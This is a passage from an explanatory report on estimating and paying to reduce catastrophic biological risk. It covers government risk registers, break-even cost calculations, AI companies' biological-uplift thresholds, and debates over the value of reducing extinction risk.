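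The House of Lords committee largely agreed. In *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021), it found a bias against unlikely but severe risks and warned that scoring risks by likelihood and impact could create false confidence about priorities. It also thought the government was too secretive, which kept information from local responders who needed it. Its members checked their conclusions against a restricted version of the classified assessment, but they could not discuss its contents.

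The committee's main example was COVID-19, which killed far more people than the 100 the government had projected for a new infectious disease. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) note in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* that pandemic influenza topped the register from 2008 to 2020, but that the preparations did not anticipate a disease spread by people without symptoms. A more accurate probability estimate for influenza would not have fixed that. The government now considers all five routes of transmission when it plans for a pandemic.

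Mengesha and colleagues also report that the classified assessment leaves out emerging risks more than two years away, and any with a likelihood below one in 100,000 a year. That threshold would exclude extinction if its probability were the tournament superforecasters' 0.01% by 2100, or about one in 780,000 a year, but not if it were the biorisk experts' 1%, or about one in 7,800 a year. The two-year limit has a larger effect, because it excludes any danger people expect from later technology.

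American planners publish more about cost than about likelihood. The Department of Homeland Security's first assessment of biological threats was classified. PHEMCE (2026), the federal partnership that plans the country's vaccines, drugs and other medical defences against health emergencies, estimates that $66.9 billion is needed for 2025 to 2029, or about $13 billion a year. It now considers accidental releases and a wider range of natural pathogens as well as known terrorist threats. It calculated the total "without regard to competing priorities", so an item's inclusion means that it would be useful, not that it is worth its price.

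British spending is public too. Defence Online (2026) reports about £1 billion for health protection under a new pandemic strategy and £1.83 billion for a network of biosecurity centres. An outsider cannot tell what probability, if any, either country used to set its spending.

### Expected harm as a limit for AI systems

AI companies have a similar problem when they decide how capable a model can be before it needs stronger safeguards. They set thresholds in advance, but mostly in words. Anterola and colleagues compare them. Anthropic's lower biological threshold is whether a model can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, and OpenAI's is whether it can give novices meaningful assistance compared with the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind's refers to "additional expected harm at severe scale" and is the only one of the three to mention expected harm.

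Righetti shows how to turn a capability into such a figure. In the scenario where AI helps with both laboratory work and planning, expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. At about $8.75 million per life, the extra harm is:

12,000 × $8.75 million = $105 billion a year

Righetti rounds this to $100 billion and concludes that the scenario would meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm. The scenario would also raise the annual chance of an epidemic from 0.15% to 1.0%, which over two years moves the risk from a score of 2 to 3 on the UK's scale.

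The reviewers of the model would have reached the same score for likelihood with AI assistance, but not the same verdict on harm:

| Whose estimates | Extra deaths a year | Extra harm at $8.75 million per life |
|---|---|---|
| Righetti, medians | 12,000 | $105 billion |
| All 11 reviewers, medians | 6,000 | $53 billion |
| The six experts, medians | 2,000 | $18 billion |
| Righetti, averages | About 50,000 | About $440 billion |

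The last row again assumes that the simulated answers are roughly log-normal. It is the most relevant row for a limit on expected harm, because expected harm is an average. The choice of statistic therefore matters more here than the difference between Righetti and the reviewers.

A company must also decide whether its limit covers harm per year or harm per event. An epidemic that killed 2.5 million people would cause about $22 trillion of harm at this value, far above $100 billion however unlikely the epidemic was. Anterola and colleagues note the same mismatch with California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, which refers to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage. They use the $1 billion as a rough reference for annual harm but acknowledge that the law does not work that way.

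A proposal published in July 2026 would set a common minimum threshold and a shared way of measuring it. Companies could set a stricter threshold but not a looser one. The method uses a step model to estimate the expected harm from each type of attack, subtracts the harm that would have happened without AI, and adjusts for how a company releases its AI model. In the proposal's illustrative figures for cyberattacks, restricting access would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of its level under public access to bring the extra harm below $1 billion a year.

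For biology, the proposed threshold is only a specification. It might apply when simulations show at least a 10% chance that AI has doubled attackers' probability of success, counting only gains at the steps that hold attackers back most. Nobody can apply it yet, because the expert estimates it needs do not exist and no current test both covers the whole sequence of steps and is hard enough to be informative.

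People can agree on a doubling of risk more easily than on a dollar figure, because a doubling doesn't require a baseline. But without a baseline, a doubling gives little indication of the size of the danger. Righetti's 90% interval for baseline deaths is 146 to 35,000 a year, and across that range doubling the risk would add between $1.3 billion and $306 billion of expected harm.

### Which disagreements change a decision

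Often a planner does not need to know the probability, only whether it is above the level at which a measure pays for itself. Suppose a measure costs $1 billion a year and cuts the risk of an attack that starts an epidemic by a tenth. If the epidemic would kill 2.5 million people, and each life is worth $8.75 million, the break-even probability *p* satisfies:

*p* × 0.1 × 2.5 million × $8.75 million = $1 billion

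*p* ≈ 0.046% a year, or about one in 2,200

Righetti's 0.15% and the reviewers' 0.1% are both well above this threshold, so either estimate would justify buying the measure. The Forecasting Research Institute's medians of 0.3% and 0.2% are also above it, though they include accidents. Even if accidents made up four-fifths of the 0.3%, the remaining 0.06% would be enough. A planner could therefore decide without settling which median is best.

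Individual forecasters disagreed widely. In the institute's first survey of forecasts linked to the laboratory trial, the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%. At 0.005%, the measure prevents about $110 million of harm a year, less than half of what it costs. At 1%, it prevents $22 billion. A planner torn between those two answers does not have to decide which is right. They should buy the measure if they give the higher one even a 5% chance of being correct, because their average probability is then about 0.055%.

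A more expensive measure, costing $10 billion a year with everything else the same, has a break-even probability of 0.46%. All of those medians are below that, but the estimates that assume AI assistance, Righetti's 1.0% and the reviewers' 0.6%, are above it. Whether to spend the larger sum therefore depends on whether AI is providing that assistance, and evidence from laboratory trials could change the answer.

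The other inputs can matter just as much as the probability:

| Change to the $1 billion example | Break-even annual probability |
|---|---|
| None | 0.05% |
| The epidemic kills 10 million people | 0.01% |
| The epidemic kills 100,000 people | 1.1% |
| The measure cuts the risk by 1%, not 10% | 0.46% |
| Each life is worth $1.3 million | 0.31% |
| Only American deaths count, at 4% of the total | 1.1% |

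Glennerster and colleagues use the $1.3 million figure for the whole world. Rich countries' governments use higher values for their own citizens, so $8.75 million is high for a global death toll. With the lower value, the break-even point is almost exactly the experts' 0.3%, so small differences between medians become important. The last row shows why a single government may decline to pay for something that would benefit the world. If several governments shared the cost, the first row would be a better guide.

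The 10% is the least supported input. It has to account for attackers who change their plans in response to the measure, and surveys of the overall probability provide no evidence about such changes.

### Paying to prevent the most extreme events

These calculations leave out extinction, which some researchers think should dominate the budget. Millett and Snyder-Beattie, whose extinction estimates appeared earlier, asked what it would cost to save a year of life by reducing that risk. They supposed that $250 billion spent over a century would cut it by 1% of its value. They also supposed that humanity would otherwise have about 10^16 years of life ahead, equal to ten billion people for a million years. With the 2% from the 2008 Oxford survey, the cost is:

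$250 billion ÷ (0.02 × 0.01 × 10^16) ≈ $0.13 per year of life

Their lowest estimate, from laboratory research, gives a cost of about $1,600 per year of life saved. Both figures are far below $220,000, which is roughly what a year of life is worth if a life with forty years left is valued at $8.75 million. They concluded that reducing the risk of extinction could be better value than reducing smaller biological risks, even on conservative assumptions.

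The philosopher David Thorstad (2023) challenges this kind of arithmetic in *Mistakes in the Moral Mathematics of Existential Risk*. One objection concerns cumulative risk, the total chance of extinction over the whole future. Reducing the risk in one century hardly changes that total if the danger returns in the next. If the risk is 20% every century, humanity's chance of lasting a million years is 0.8^10,000, or about 10^−969, and eliminating this century's risk would only multiply that chance by 1.25. Anyone who claims to have reduced cumulative risk by even a tiny fraction is therefore also making a claim about thousands of later centuries.

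Thorstad's other objection is about background risk, the danger from everything the measure does not address. People saved from an engineered pandemic could still die out in a nuclear war. If the background risk is a constant *r* per century, humanity can expect about 1/*r* more centuries, however safe it becomes from disease. Applying this to Millett and Snyder-Beattie's figures, with the population still at ten billion, gives:

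| Source of the extinction estimate | No background risk for a million years | 1% per century | 20% per century |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 survey | $0.13 | $13 | $250 |
| Power law, terrorism | $18 | $1,800 | $36,000 |
| Laboratory research, lowest | $1,600 | $160,000 | $3.1 million |

The objection is strong because it raises every cost in the last column about 2,000-fold. It is also awkward for people who think the world is very dangerous, since high risk from other sources reduces the benefit of removing any one risk. They can reply that the danger will fall once humanity learns to manage its new technologies, which would restore most of the long future. They may be right, but that claim needs its own argument. Even at a risk of 20% per century, spending is worthwhile under the survey and power-law estimates, and fails only under the lowest one.

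Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley (2023) avoid most of this dispute in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* by counting only people alive now. They propose a package of measures against pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters that they expect to cost the United States less than $400 billion over a decade and to cut the risk of an existential catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. In a population of about 330 million, that would save at least 330,000 American lives in expectation, at no more than about $1.2 million each, well below the value American agencies place on saving a life. They argue that democratic governments could accept this reasoning, whereas policies based on the interests of distant future generations could require extreme sacrifices from today's voters.

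The weak point in this calculation is the assumed risk reduction of 0.1 percentage points. At $8.75 million per life, the package would break even with a reduction of 0.014 points, so the assumed figure could be seven times too high and the package would still be worth its cost. The tournament's biorisk experts put the risk of extinction from an engineered pathogen at roughly 0.13% per decade, and removing about a tenth of that would cover the whole cost. The superforecasters put it at about 0.0013%. If they are right, even eliminating the risk would not cover the cost, and the package would be worthwhile only if it also prevented smaller pandemics and other kinds of disaster.

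### Planning without agreement on a number

Mengesha and colleagues think officials should rely much less on likelihoods for risks like these. They propose listing many different scenarios and identifying which government capabilities would help in most of them. The Lords committee likewise recommended general resilience over attempts to forecast individual risks. Their case is reasonable. When forecasts differ by orders of magnitude and nobody can test them, a ranking can make guesses look like measurements, and officials may then prepare too narrowly for whichever risk ranks first.

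The usual reply is that a decision still implies a probability when officials refuse to state one. Officials who accept the other inputs in the $1 billion example but reject the measure are acting as though the risk were below 0.05% a year. Stating the number lets others challenge it. But a minister may reject the measure because they doubt it would work or have a better use for the money, so a budget alone doesn't show how likely they think an attack is.

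Planning by capabilities also gives some risks more weight than others, though not explicitly. Mengesha and colleagues count every scenario equally, so the mix of scenarios determines how much each kind of risk counts, as probabilities otherwise would. They give the example of the United States, where the government derived a list of capabilities from 15 national planning scenarios. Twelve of these involved terrorism, so the list leaned towards it. They recommend choosing scenarios systematically, for instance by covering both intended and unintended events. In a pilot on AI-related crises, they rated only 13 of 65 capabilities. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries came near the top under nearly every decision rule they tried, but they treat that ranking as provisional.

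Much of biological defence suits this approach, because the same tools work whether an outbreak is natural, accidental or deliberate. The aims of the UK government's *UK Biological Security Strategy* (2025) include a national surveillance network, diagnostic tests that can reach the population quickly, and response plans that officials have tested in advance. Such measures can be worth their cost even if no attack happens. Madhav and colleagues expect natural respiratory pandemics to kill an average of 2.5 million people a year. If each life is valued at $8.75 million, a $1 billion measure would have to prevent only one in 22,000 of those deaths to justify its cost. With Glennerster and colleagues' much lower death toll and value of $1.3 million per life, it would still have to prevent only about one in 300.

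Flexibility matters because a stockpile for one known disease may be useless against another. Britain's influenza plans, for example, were partly useless against Covid-19 in 2020. An altered pathogen could also defeat a vaccine or test that worked against the natural one, so planners cannot assume that every defence against natural outbreaks will be as effective against engineered ones.

The probability of an attack matters most for measures with few other uses, such as requiring companies that sell synthetic DNA to check their customers. These checks would not help against natural pandemics, so their value depends on how likely misuse is and how much of it they would stop.
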